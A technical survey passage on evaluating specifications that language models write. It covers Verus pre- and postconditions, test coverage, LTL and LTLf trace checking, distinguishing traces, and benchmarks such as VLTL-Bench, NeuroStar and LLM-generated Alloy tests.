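### Solving a problem without specifying it

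A model might write a wrong specification because it cannot solve the underlying problem. To investigate this, Agarwal and colleagues took the problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a failing specification and kept those with exactly one correct output per input, so that they could judge a program by comparing its outputs with the expected ones. Of the 187 problems with results, the model solved 153 (82%) in Python.

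Only 54 specifications in the whole benchmark failed to compile, so for at least 99 of these 153 problems the model wrote a correct program and a specification that compiled but was wrong.

The results from Chen and colleagues also suggest that unfamiliarity with Verus is not the whole explanation. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B solved 71.2% of their programming problems but wrote passing specifications for fewer than 18%, even though both tasks used Python. The specification task demands more because a program only has to produce a right output for each legal input, while a specification must also rule out wrong outputs and illegal inputs.

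### Recurring errors

Agarwal and colleagues describe three recurring kinds of error.

GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini both left an input guarantee out of their preconditions for one task. The program is given n rectangles, at least n − 1 of which are guaranteed to share a point, and must find such a point. Both preconditions checked the coordinates of each rectangle but not this guarantee, so they accepted a hack with three vertically stacked rectangles, no two of which share a point. No program can return a correct answer for this input, so no program could be verified against either precondition combined with a correct postcondition.

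**Accepting wrong outputs.** Another task is to divide the integers in a range into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, which is necessary but not sufficient. For the range from 3 to 6, its postcondition accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

Gemini's postcondition for a third task rejected a correct output. The task asks how many points with integer coordinates lie inside at least one of several circles centred on the x-axis. The postcondition calculated the answer by building a list of horizontal intervals, sorting them and merging any that overlapped, but the calculation was wrong. For a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and a circle of radius 1 centred at 1, it rejected the right answer, 13. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a simpler specification that counted the points in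 each vertical column, and it passed every test.

The last example shows that a postcondition written as a second program for the task can have bugs of its own. *CodeSpecBench* adds evidence that input conditions are a common difficulty. Chen and colleagues analysed failed test cases for GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B on the self-contained problems and attributed about half of them to errors in the types and ranges of values.

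### How many test cases are enough

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how many errors they would have found with fewer tests. Suppose that a group contains T tests and a specification passes P of them. If the evaluator used only k tests, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one failure would be

1 − C(P, k) / C(T, k),

with C(a, b) as in the formula for accept@k. For a specification that fails 5 of 50 tests, this chance is 69% with ten tests, 93% with twenty and 99% with thirty. The last ten tests add much less than the second ten.

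The benchmark showed the same pattern. If a specification failed somewhere, a few dozen tests per group were usually enough to reveal the failure. The group with right outputs needed the most tests, and errors in some models' specifications kept appearing up to about 50 to 75 tests. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the benchmark has enough tests to catch most of the errors that such tests can expose.

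Catching rare errors still takes many tests. If only one of the 50 tests exposes an error, a random 30 of them will include that test just 60% of the time. The calculation also excludes errors that none of the existing tests exposes.

### Which test cases expose which errors

Wang and colleagues studied what their own tests missed by introducing known errors. They started from specifications that Verus had proved equivalent to a reference and that passed all their tests. They then made the precondition or postcondition stronger or weaker, keeping the change only if the program still verified. This produced 943 altered specifications:

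| Change relative to the reference | Altered specifications | Exposed by the tests | Main kind of test that exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | 394 | 391 | legal inputs with right outputs |
| Weaker precondition | 62 | 46 | illegal inputs |
| Weaker postcondition | 415 | 334 | wrong outputs |
| Stronger postcondition | 72 | 0 | none |

The tests missed some weaker preconditions because each illegal input broke more than one rule. In one task, the precondition required a number N to be positive and an array to have length N. Deleting the first requirement made the precondition accept N = 0, but it still rejected every illegal input in the tests because each one also broke a remaining rule.

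The same thing could happen in the binary-search example. The array [3, 2, 3] exposes the missing requirement that the array be sorted. But if the test also gave its length as 4, the flawed precondition would reject it for having the wrong length, and the missing requirement would go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that each illegal input break a different rule and each wrong output violate a different requirement.

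The tests exposed none of the stronger postconditions because all the correct outputs came from running the reference program. Each altered postcondition still accepted everything the verified program could return, and that program presumably behaved like the reference. Exposing a postcondition that is too strong requires a correct answer that the program does not return. For example, if a program for finding the shared elements of two arrays always returns [4, 5], its outputs cannot show that a specification wrongly rejects [5, 4]. Hacks can help because their outputs come from many different programs, some of which may return other correct answers.

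## Temporal-logic formulas checked on traces

The specification of a system that runs continuously has to relate events at different times, as in "every request is eventually granted". Engineers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977. A short calculation determines whether any single trace satisfies an LTL formula, so checking a formula against an example requires neither a program nor a prover.

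### Evaluating a formula on a trace

Formulas combine the basic statements recorded in a trace, called atomic propositions, with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next") is true at a moment if φ is true at the following moment.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later moment.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later moment.
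- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment from now until then.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first moment. A formula without temporal operators therefore constrains only that moment. In *LTLGUARD* (2026), Andresel, Mateis and colleagues had small language models translate requirements into LTL. For "p and q should not be both true", one output was ¬(p ∧ q), which allows both to be true from the second moment on. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread LTL, suggests that some participants made a similar mistake, thinking that a formula could skip the start of a trace.

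LTL is defined over infinite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi's variant from 2013, LTLf, keeps the same operators but lets a trace end, as *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) explains. On a finite trace, one works backwards from the last moment, using these rules:

| Formula | Value at a moment | Value assumed after the end |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ at the next moment | false |
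| F φ | φ now, or F φ at the next moment | false |
| G φ | φ now, and G φ at the next moment | true |
| φ U ψ | ψ now, or both φ now and φ U ψ at the next moment | false |

The requirement "every request is eventually granted" becomes G(req → F grant). This is the calculation for a trace with a request, a pause, a grant and a final moment in which nothing happens:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
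|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | request | none | grant | none |
| F grant | true | true | true | false |
| req → F grant | true | true | true | true |
| G(req → F grant) | true | true | true | true |

At moment 4, F grant is false, but the implication is true because there is no request. Without the grant at moment 3, F grant would be false throughout. The implication would then be false at moment 1, and so would the whole formula.

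An infinite trace has no last moment from which to work backwards, so testers use traces made of a finite prefix and a loop that repeats forever. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) has language models write traces in this "lasso" form. Every moment in the loop recurs, so F φ is true throughout the loop if φ is true anywhere in it, and G φ is true there only if φ is true everywhere in it. For φ U ψ, the checker assumes the formula is false after the loop's last moment and works backwards through the loop twice. The second pass corrects any value that depended on that assumption. Once the values in the loop are known, the checker works backwards through the prefix as it would on a finite trace.

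A trace in which requests and grants alternate forever satisfies G(req → F grant), because F grant is true at every moment. If the trace is request, grant, request and then nothing forever, it violates the formula, because F grant is false from the third moment on and the last request is never granted.

### One requirement and four traces

Suppose a model translates "every request is eventually granted" as F grant, which requires a grant at some point but doesn't mention requests. The table compares this candidate with the correct formula and three others. In each trace, nothing happens after the events listed:

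| Formula | Request, pause, grant (right) | Request only (wrong) | No events (right) | Grant, then request (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(req → F grant) | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| F grant | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| GF grant | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| G grant | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| G(req → FG grant) | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |

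A tester with only the first two traces would accept both G(req → F grant) and F grant. Those traces begin with the same request and differ only in whether a grant follows, so they test whether the formula's verdict depends on the grant, but not whether it also depends on the request or the order of the two events. The trace with no events shows that F grant is too strong, because it requires a grant even when there is no request. The trace with the grant before the request shows that F grant is also too weak, because the earlier grant satisfies it even though no grant follows the request.

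The last three formulas in the table are based on real outputs from Qwen2.5-14B in the tests by Andresel and colleagues. Given six sentences such as "Every message is eventually delivered", the model without additional tools wrote the GF form for three. GF grant requires grants to keep occurring forever. With additional tools, the model still wrote G(delivered) for "No message is left undelivered" and the FG form for "No request remains ungranted". The trace with a single granted request is enough to show that all three formulas are wrong.

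The four traces together still leave the requirement ambiguous. Andresel and colleagues note that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later step. The formula G(req → XF grant), which requires the grant to come strictly after the request, gives the same verdicts on all four traces as G(req → F grant). Only a trace in which a request and its grant occur in the same step can distinguish the two formulas. Tools can search for such traces automatically, as the next section describes.

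### When the triggering event never occurs

The formula G(req → F grant) is true on the trace with no events only because no request occurs, so the part about grants doesn't affect the result. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The formula is not a vacuous specification, which would accept every trace.

The term "vacuous" comes from model checking, where a tool checks a formula against all the traces a system can produce. *LASA* (2025) gives the standard definition: a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and some part of it makes no difference to the result. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a 2001 report by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification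 or the assumptions about the environment. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts that commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as a standard step.

If the suspect part occurs only once in the formula, it can be checked simply by replacing it with "false" (or "true", if it occurs in a negative position) and evaluating the formula again. For example, replacing F grant in G(req → F grant) gives G(req → false), which means that no request ever occurs. If the system still satisfies the new formula, F grant had no effect on the original result.

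The same replacement shows what a positive example tests. The trace with a granted request violates G(req → false), so it tests the part about grants. The trace with no events satisfies G(req → false), as well as G(req → F launch) and any other formula of the form G(req → φ). A test suite whose positive traces contained no requests would therefore not test what should follow a request. A trace without requests is still worth including, because only the trace with no events revealed that F grant requires a grant even when there is no request.

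### Traces that end and traces that continue

A log from a running server is the beginning of a trace that is still going on. If it shows a request and then nothing, the verdict depends on what the tester takes the log to be:

| How to read "request, then nothing" | Verdict of G(req → F grant) |
|---|---|
| The start of a run that will continue | undecided |
| An infinite trace in which nothing else ever happens | rejects |
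| A complete finite trace, under LTLf | rejects |

Over infinite traces, no finite prefix can refute or confirm the requirement that every request is eventually granted, because a grant may still come and another request may follow. A ban such as G ¬(p ∧ q) can be refuted by a finite prefix, since one moment with both p and q violates it whatever happens later. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) calls a prefix with such a violation a bad prefix. A negative example for an "eventually" requirement must therefore include either a loop in which the awaited event never occurs or a declared last moment.

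LTLf suits tasks that end. *Time to Reason* (2026) names planning and business process analysis as typical uses. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses temporal formulas over finite traces to check AI agents that call software tools, with rules such as "every opened file must eventually be closed". An agent breaks this rule if its run ends with a file still open.

Where a trace ends also affects which errors a test can expose. Over infinite traces, GF grant requires infinitely many grants, while FG grant requires a grant at every moment from some point on. On a finite trace, both mean only that a grant occurs at the last moment. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) discusses other formulas that are equivalent on finite traces but not on infinite ones. The positive example request, pause, grant satisfies G(req → F grant), F grant, GF grant and G(req → FG grant). If one more moment follows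 in which nothing happens, the trace violates the last two formulas, so the longer example is a stronger test.

The "next" operator, X, also has two versions that differ at the end of a trace. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes strong next, which is false at the last moment, from weak next, which is true there. Under G(req → X grant), a request at the last moment violates the formula with strong next, even if every earlier request was granted one moment later, but not with weak next. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022) gives a four-moment trace on which the two versions disagree in this way. A tester needs a trace that ends with a request to tell which version a model used.

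### VLTL-Bench: two traces per formula

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, built VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that supplies traces along with the correct formulas. They took 36 pairs of sentences and formulas from an earlier tool, nl2spec, and added seven of their own. For each of the 43 pairs, they wrote a short trace that satisfies the formula and another that violates it.

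These became templates. For each entry, a program picks a template and fills it with actions and objects from one of three scenarios: a warehouse robot, traffic-light control, or search and rescue. It fills in the traces the same way, and GPT-4o then removes entries whose English it classifies as nonsensical. This produces about 22,000 entries, or roughly 500 per template. If a template's two traces cannot expose a mistake, that mistake will go undetected in every entry made from the template. For the request-grant requirement, a minimal pair of traces would look much like the first two in the table above, which the formula F grant passes.

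The traces also follow the reference formula's interpretation of the English. Andresel and colleagues discuss the sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" from the nl2spec collection. The reference formula requires c to hold eventually whenever at least one of a and b is false, but a reader could just as well require this only when both are false. A trace where a is always true and b and c are always false violates the reference formula but satisfies the other reading.

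English and colleagues tested three translation systems. NL2LTL uses a language model to match a sentence to formula templates, nl2spec prompts a language model for a translation, and NL2TL uses T5, a small model trained for the task. When the sentences already contained placeholders such as "prop_1", NL2TL produced the right formula for every test sentence. Using GPT-4.1-mini, nl2spec was right for 88% to 92% of sentences and NL2LTL for 37% to 42%.

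Placeholders have no meaning on a trace, so a further step, called grounding, replaces each one with a proposition from the scenario. These are the 2025 results after a language model had done the grounding, with nine examples in its prompt:

| System | Scenario | Accepted the satisfying trace | Rejected the violating trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL | search and rescue | 75.0% | 79.4% | 54.4% |
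| NL2TL | traffic light | 80.2% | 80.6% | 60.8% |
| NL2TL | warehouse | 71.4% | 74.8% | 46.2% |
| nl2spec | search and rescue | 47.4% | 48.0% | 34.8% |
| nl2spec | traffic light | 47.2% | 46.0% | 33.6% |
| nl2spec | warehouse | 46.0% | 44.2% | 29.6% |
| NL2LTL | search and rescue | 61.6% | 61.4% | 35.4% |
| NL2LTL | traffic light | 64.6% | 60.2% | 38.4% |
| NL2LTL | warehouse | 52.4% | 58.6% | 26.2% |

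NL2TL had made no mistakes with placeholders, so grounding must account for its losses.

### Why grounding fails

Grounding is hard because people rarely use a system's own names for things. One warehouse sentence mentions a "long chair" and a "glass for alcoholic beverage", which must appear in the formula as `bench` and `wine_glass`. With the nine examples, GPT-4.1-mini matched 77% of individual propositions in search and rescue, 67% in traffic-light control and 24% in the warehouse. A formula needs all its propositions to be right, and GPT-4.1-mini got the complete set right for 60%, 46% and 8% of the sentences, respectively.

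English and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the scenario, which helped GPT-4.1-mini in the warehouse but lowered its scores in the other two scenarios. As printed in the paper, the warehouse description lists the robot's actions and the kinds of thing they apply to, but not the names of the 80 kinds of object, so the model would still have had to guess that the long chair was a `bench`.

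*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, gives a small trained model the full list of permitted names to choose from. The model picks the action first and then an object of the right type. The team reports that 95.5% of the resulting formulas were equivalent to the reference, 1.4 times the best earlier result. Grounding is evidently much easier with a complete list of names, although a newly described system may not have one.

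### Credit for formulas with the wrong propositions

A formula about the wrong object can still classify one of the two traces correctly. If the robot must eventually deliver the bench but the formula is F deliver(chair), the formula rejects both traces because neither includes a chair, so it is right about the violating one. If p never occurs in either trace, G ¬p accepts both and is right about the satisfying one. The same is true of G(p → F q), which both traces then satisfy vacuously.

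The published percentages reveal how often this happened. For example, subtracting the "both" column from the acceptance column gives the share of formulas that accepted both traces. These are the results for NL2TL with each grounding prompt:

| Prompt | Scenario | Both verdicts right | Accepted both traces | Rejected both traces | Neither verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine examples | search and rescue | 54.4% | 20.6% | 25.0% | 0% |
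| Nine examples | traffic light | 60.8% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Nine examples | warehouse | 46.2% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 0% |
| Scenario description | search and rescue | 22.1% | 5.4% | 28.7% | 43.8% |
| Scenario description | traffic light | 54.5% | 18.1% | 21.8% | 5.6% |
| Scenario description | warehouse | 23.5% | 9.8% | 28.9% | 37.8% |

With the nine examples, every failing formula got exactly one trace right, as expected of formulas whose propositions don't occur in the traces. Rejecting both traces was only slightly more common than accepting both. With the scenario description, rejecting both was much more common in two of the three scenarios, so the rejection column makes those formulas look better than they are. The last column may include output that could not be evaluated, since a formula would seldom get both traces wrong.

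The acceptance and rejection columns are therefore misleading on their own. The formula "false" would score 0% on acceptance and 100% on rejection, and a system that always chose the wrong propositions would average about 50% across the two. Only the joint column gives such formulas no credit.

English and colleagues argue that trace verdicts can replace comparison with a reference formula. Eight of their nine joint scores match the systems' reported end-to-end accuracy exactly, and the ninth differs by 0.7 points, which seems to support this. But the joint scores are hard to reconcile with the grounding results. NL2TL's warehouse formulas gave the correct verdict on both traces 46.2% of the time, yet no model with either prompt found the complete set of warehouse propositions for more than 13.0% of sentences.

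A partly wrong formula can pass both traces. Suppose the robot must always be delivering the bench, waiting, or searching for the wine glass. If it waits throughout the satisfying trace and does none of the three in the violating one, a formula that gets only "waiting" right still classifies both traces correctly. Alternatively, the grounding test may have counted harmless differences as errors. The paper doesn't establish which explanation is right, so the near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that two traces are enough.

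### Checks that need no traces

Some errors can be detected from the formula alone, without writing or labeling any examples. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) checks whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it, and non-trivial, meaning that it accepts some traces and rejects others. The system uses Spot, a library that converts a formula into an automaton accepting the same traces. A formula is contradictory if its automaton accepts no trace, and always true if the automaton for its negation accepts no trace.

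F grant, GF grant and G grant are all satisfiable and non-trivial, so a wrong formula can pass both checks. Quansah and Bonnah's system, built on the language model Flan-T5-XL, produced well-formed formulas that passed both checks for 86.2% of the test requirements, but only 27.8% of its outputs were equivalent to the reference. Quansah and Bonnah report that parsing and the two checks caught 28.4% of the errors. The overall pass rate implies that they caught even fewer, about 19%, since 72.2% of outputs were wrong and only 13.8% failed.

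In a sample of 100 undetected errors, the most common problem, at 41%, was an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula. Confusion between similar operators, such as "until" and its variants, made up another 28%. An example of the first kind is writing (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r). A trace where only p and q are true at the first moment, and nothing is true afterwards, distinguishes the two formulas. It violates the first because p U q is true at the first moment but r is false. It satisfies the second because p is true at the first moment and q → r is true at the second, where q is false.

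Checking several requirements together can reveal more. Andresel and colleagues gave LTLGuard three: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The correct translation is

G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request,

which no trace satisfies. The third requirement is essential. Without it, a trace with no requests would satisfy the other two vacuously, and the checker would report no conflict.

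When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model wrongly produced G ¬request. The checker again found a contradiction, between G ¬request and F request, which pointed to the translation error. With two other wordings, one configuration of LTLGuard translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". This made the combined formula satisfiable, so the check missed the conflict. A single well-chosen trace can expose a wrong formula even when it contradicts no other formula, which a consistency check cannot do.

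### Formulas for the plans of AI agents

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, apply temporal logic to AI agents that write a plan as a short program before carrying it out. Their system turns the plan into a finite-state model and checks formulas against every path through the model before the agent calls any tool. The formulas are in computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL that can also express whether an event happens on all paths (written as A in front of an operator) or only on some.

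Some of the formulas come from the user's instructions. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, doesn't write them directly. It fills in one of ten forms, such as "a requires eventual b", and ordinary code checks the names against a fixed list and produces the formula. In one case, every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated. The extracted formula is

AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)),

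which has the same structure as the request-grant requirement.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested the extracted formulas on 20 cases, each with a handwritten correct plan and a handwritten violating plan. The formulas accepted every correct plan and rejected every violating one. A pair of plans has the same limitation as a pair of traces. For the ticket rule, the violating plan creates a ticket and never closes it, so the weaker reading AF(resolve ∨ escalate) would reject it too. That formula would also wrongly reject a plan that never creates a ticket. The researchers also compared each extracted formula with a handwritten one and found that all 20 matched, which is stronger evidence than the plans alone.

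There were few cases, and the developers chose them to fit the ten forms. A larger test covered 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for AI agents. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 tasks (87.6%), or 88 when also counting actions that it correctly made conditional. Every name it used was on the permitted list, even in the tasks it got wrong. The list prevents invented propositions, but the model can still choose a real action that the user didn't ask for.

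## Finding examples that separate rival readings, and judging them

Handpicked traces can miss the one point on which two readings differ. The four traces in the previous section, for instance, don't separate G(req → F grant) from G(req → XF grant). To separate them, a tester needs a *distinguishing example*, a behaviour that one candidate specification accepts and another rejects. A program can compute one for temporal formulas. Someone must then label the example by deciding whether the requirement allows it. A wrong label can make the tester throw out the right candidate.

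### Computing a distinguishing trace

The computation uses finite automata. An automaton reads a trace one moment at a time, moves from state to state, and accepts the trace if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Software can translate any LTLf formula into an automaton that accepts the same traces and has exactly one next state for every possible moment. Given two candidate formulas φ and ψ, the search for a trace that φ accepts and ψ rejects has four steps:

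1. Translate both formulas into automata.
2. In the automaton for ψ, swap the accepting and non-accepting states. The result, called the complement, accepts exactly the traces that ψ rejects.
3. Intersect the automaton for φ with this complement. The intersection runs the two side by side and accepts a trace only if both accept it.
4. From the starting state, explore all traces of one moment, then all traces of two moments, and so on, skipping states already reached. The first accepted trace is a shortest one.

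A second search with φ and ψ exchanged looks for a trace that only ψ accepts. If both searches run out of states without finding a trace, the formulas are equivalent. On infinite traces, swapping accepting and non-accepting states does not generally produce the complement, so the software translates ¬ψ into an automaton instead. Any example it finds has the prefix-and-loop form described earlier.

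For the two request formulas, the search returns a single moment with both a request and a grant. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, discuss a subtler case from an existing benchmark, the robot instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there". Call the two places A and B. On the loose reading, the robot must visit A and later end up at B for good. The strict reading adds that the robot must not be at B before its first visit to A. These formulas express the two readings:

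- loose: F(A ∧ FG B)
- strict: (¬B U A) ∧ F(A ∧ FG B)

Assume that the robot can be in only one place at a time. The loose automaton then has three states: A not yet visited, A visited but the robot not at B, and A visited with the robot at B. Only the last is accepting. The strict automaton has a fourth state for a robot that reached B too early, and it can never leave that state. The shortest distinguishing trace is B, A, B:

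| Moment | Robot's position | Loose automaton | Strict automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A not yet visited | B too early |
| 2 | A | A visited, not at B | B too early |
| 3 | B | A visited, at B: accepts | B too early: rejects |

The search in the other direction finds nothing, because every trace that satisfies the strict formula also satisfies the loose one. Asking whether the robot may pass through B on its way to A is therefore enough to choose between the two formulas.

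Without the assumption that the robot is never at A and B at the same time, the search would return a shorter trace in which the robot is first at B and then at both at once. That trace separates the formulas, but nobody can sensibly say whether the instruction allows it, because it is impossible. Adding a third automaton, for G ¬(A ∧ B), to the intersection excludes such traces.

### How NeuroStar uses disagreements

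Saha and colleagues built NeuroStar, a system that translates English into LTLf by looking for disagreements between several candidate formulas. It needs a list of permitted propositions with a description of each. The system then works in rounds:

1. Four generators each write a formula. They are two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each run at a low and a high temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. Each prompt includes five worked examples.
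2. NeuroStar checks every formula's syntax and propositions, and returns faulty ones to their generator for repair.
3. It translates the formulas into automata and computes two difference automata for each candidate.
4. It extracts up to five traces from each difference automaton, none longer than five moments. It chooses them to cover as many of the automaton's transitions as possible.
5. Kimi K2.5 acts as the judge. It describes each trace and decides whether the English allows it.
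6. If the candidates have not converged, each generator receives the verdicts on its formula, the judge's reasons and all the candidates without their sources, and writes a new formula.

Let L_i be the set of traces that candidate i accepts. The two difference automata accept these sets:

- U_i = L_i minus the union of all the other candidates' sets
- V_i = the union of all the other candidates' sets, minus L_i

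U_i contains the traces that only candidate i accepts. If the judge finds one of them wrong, candidate i should stop accepting it. V_i contains the traces that candidate i rejects and at least one other candidate accepts. If the judge finds one of these right, candidate i should start accepting it.

A candidate counts as stable if the judge suggests few changes to it. Once at least three candidates are stable, NeuroStar picks the one closest to the others, measured by how much their sets of short traces overlap. It returns this formula if another stable candidate is close enough. It also stops if all the candidates are equivalent.

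Under these definitions, NeuroStar handles the two kinds of error differently. Suppose three generators use the loose reading of the robot instruction and one uses the strict reading, which is right. The trace B, A, B is in none of the loose candidates' U sets, because the other loose candidates accept it too. It appears only in the strict candidate's V set, and the judge correctly decides against adding it. If an empty set counts as needing no changes, as it does when all the candidates agree, then all four candidates are stable and NeuroStar returns a loose formula despite the judge's correct verdict.

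If three candidates are too strong in the same way, each one's V set contains the missing trace, and the judge can ask all three to add it. The loop can therefore correct a majority that is too strong but may not correct one that is too weak. Comparing each pair of candidates, as in the robot example, would reveal both kinds of error.

### Ambiguous and faulty benchmarks

Saha and colleagues found so many problems in four existing benchmarks that they removed 154 sentence-formula pairs, or 48% of the total:

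| Problem | Effect on the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The formula was wrong, always true, always false, or changed its meaning on finite traces | 18 pairs removed |
| The test sentence also appeared in the training data | 76 pairs removed, all from one benchmark |
| The strict and loose readings led to different formulas | 60 pairs removed, from two benchmarks |
| The word "there" could refer to either of two places | 7 sentences reworded |

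One sentence of the last kind forbids visiting AP1 before AP2, then tells the robot to "enter and remain there". The reference formula takes "there" to mean AP1, but it could also mean AP2. If A and B again stand for the two places, the trace B, A satisfies the first reading and violates the second. The writer of the instruction could show which reading was meant by labelling that one trace, but a translation system has only the sentence.

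The benchmarks consistently used the loose reading for words like "first". Saha and colleagues argue for the strict one, reasoning that a writer who includes a word means it to make a difference. They removed the 60 pairs instead of relabeling them, since a sentence with several such words may have more than two readings. This is defensible, but it also removed sentences whose reference formulas disagreed with the reading they prefer.

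The scores show the effect of the removal. ConfoNL contains instructions for robots, and SynthNL consists of synthetic sentences. AdaRule, the previous best system, learns translation rules from training data. These are the shares of formulas equivalent to the reference:

| Method | ConfoNL, all usable pairs | ConfoNL, ambiguous pairs removed | SynthNL, all usable pairs | SynthNL, ambiguous pairs removed |
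|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRule | 77.6% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| A single model with five examples | 86.2% | 93.4% | 76.5% | 97.4% |
| NeuroStar | 87.8% | 96.4% | 75.8% | 100% |

Saha and colleagues report gains of 8 to 18 percentage points for NeuroStar over AdaRule on the two sets without ambiguous pairs. But a single model without automata or a judge came within about three points of NeuroStar on both. These sets contain only 84 and about 49 sentences, so three points is two or three sentences in the first and one or two in the second. Much of the lead over AdaRule must therefore come from something other than the difference automata. For example, AdaRule sometimes extracted the wrong names for propositions, whereas NeuroStar and the single model were given the names.

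On SynthNL with the ambiguous pairs included, NeuroStar scored slightly below the single model. AdaRule did best there because it could learn from the training data that the benchmark's answers favored the loose reading. Comparing candidates can show that a sentence has two readings, but not which one the benchmark's creators intended.

The method also had nothing to distinguish for most benchmark sentences, because the four generators wrote equivalent formulas for 86.7% of the ConfoNL sentences, which average nine words. For sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, the four formulas were equivalent in only 25% of cases.

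### Virginia's driving laws

Most sections of the driving code have no reference formulas. Earlier work had identified 114 sections relevant to self-driving cars and formalised six of them by hand. Saha and colleagues used those six as worked examples and ran NeuroStar on the other 108, with a list of 352 propositions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had drawn up from the text. NeuroStar converged on a formula for 107 of the 108 sections, but one of those formulas was always true.

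For each of the remaining 106 formulas, the researchers then computed a shortest trace that violated the formula, and two researchers independently judged whether the trace also violated the law. If they disagreed, a third decided. For 89 formulas (84%), the majority judged that the trace broke the law. Some of the other 17 formulas may still be correct, because the raters were to call a trace a violation only if they were sure.

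Saha and colleagues call this test a necessary condition for correctness, because a formula that matches the law rejects only traces that break the law. A formula that rejects a legal trace is therefore too strong, but rejecting an illegal trace shows only that the formula is right about that trace. The test cannot show that a formula is too weak, because the raters did not judge any traces that a formula accepted.

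One formula in the paper illustrates this. The law requires drivers to pull over and stop for an emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", and to stay there until it has passed. Without the exception for police directions and the details of where to stop, NeuroStar's formula has this form:

G(approaching → F(stopped ∧ ((stopped U ¬approaching) ∨ G stopped)))

The operator F sets no deadline. Suppose a driver keeps going until the emergency vehicle has passed and only then pulls over. At that moment "stopped" is true and "approaching" is false, so the formula accepts the trace, even though the driver never gave way. Saha and colleagues present this formula as an example of NeuroStar's strengths, and it does handle the exception correctly. Someone would find the error only by labelling a trace that the formula accepts.

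The list of propositions caused another weakness. The law on aggressive driving describes several offences, such as speeding and following too closely, but NeuroStar reduced it to G ¬ego_aggressive_driving. A shortest trace that violates this formula is a single moment of aggressive driving. Anyone would agree that this breaks the law, even though the formula doesn't define aggressive driving.

### Tests that a model writes and labels

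Asking people to judge traces takes time, so researchers have tried having a language model supply both the example and its label. Cunha and Macedo studied this for Alloy, a language for specifying objects and the relations between them, in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). A test case in Alloy lists every object and relation in a small example, such as two people, one course, who teaches it and who is enrolled.

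The study used 43 requirements from four teaching exercises, each with a hidden correct specification. GPT-5 had to write three positive and three negative tests per requirement, or 258 in total. A test counted as valid if it ran, satisfied the exercise's earlier requirements and had the right label according to the hidden specification. With several examples of Alloy tests in the prompt, 247 tests (96%) were valid. The share fell to 79% with one example and 46% with none, mostly because of syntax errors. With the full prompt, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests and 67% of GPT-5 Mini's were valid.

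Over three runs, or 774 tests, GPT-5 produced 30 invalid ones. Eleven had syntax errors, five broke an earlier requirement and 14 had the wrong label. All but one of the wrong labels were on negative tests:

| Requirement | Wrongly labelled tests | GPT-5's misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "A professor cannot teach colleagues" | 9 negative | a colleague is any other professor |
| Users "can see ads posted by everyone" | 3 negative | users must see every ad |
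| "Only students work on projects", and every project has someone working on it | 1 negative | a student who is also a professor may not work on one |
| "Components cannot be their own parts" | 1 positive | only direct parts count, so A may be part of B and B part of A |

In the hidden specification, colleagues are professors who teach a course together. Professors in this exercise can also be students, so they should be able to take courses from professors they don't teach with. Cunha and Macedo consider this the reasonable interpretation, though they note that many students chose GPT-5's interpretation instead.

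Fewer than 2% of the tests had a wrong label, but the errors were concentrated in a few requirements. All nine negative tests for the "colleagues" requirement, three from each of three runs, were wrong. A low average error rate therefore doesn't mean that the tests for an ambiguous requirement are reliable.

Where the labels were right, the tests worked well. Cunha and Macedo ran them on thousands of different wrong specifications that users of an online Alloy tutor had written:

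| Tests per requirement | Average share of wrong specifications that passed every test |
|---|---|
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 38.1% |
| 2 positive, 2 negative | 17.0% |
| 3 positive, 3 negative | 9.9% |
| 4 positive, 4 negative | 7.5% |
| 5 positive, 5 negative | 6.4% |

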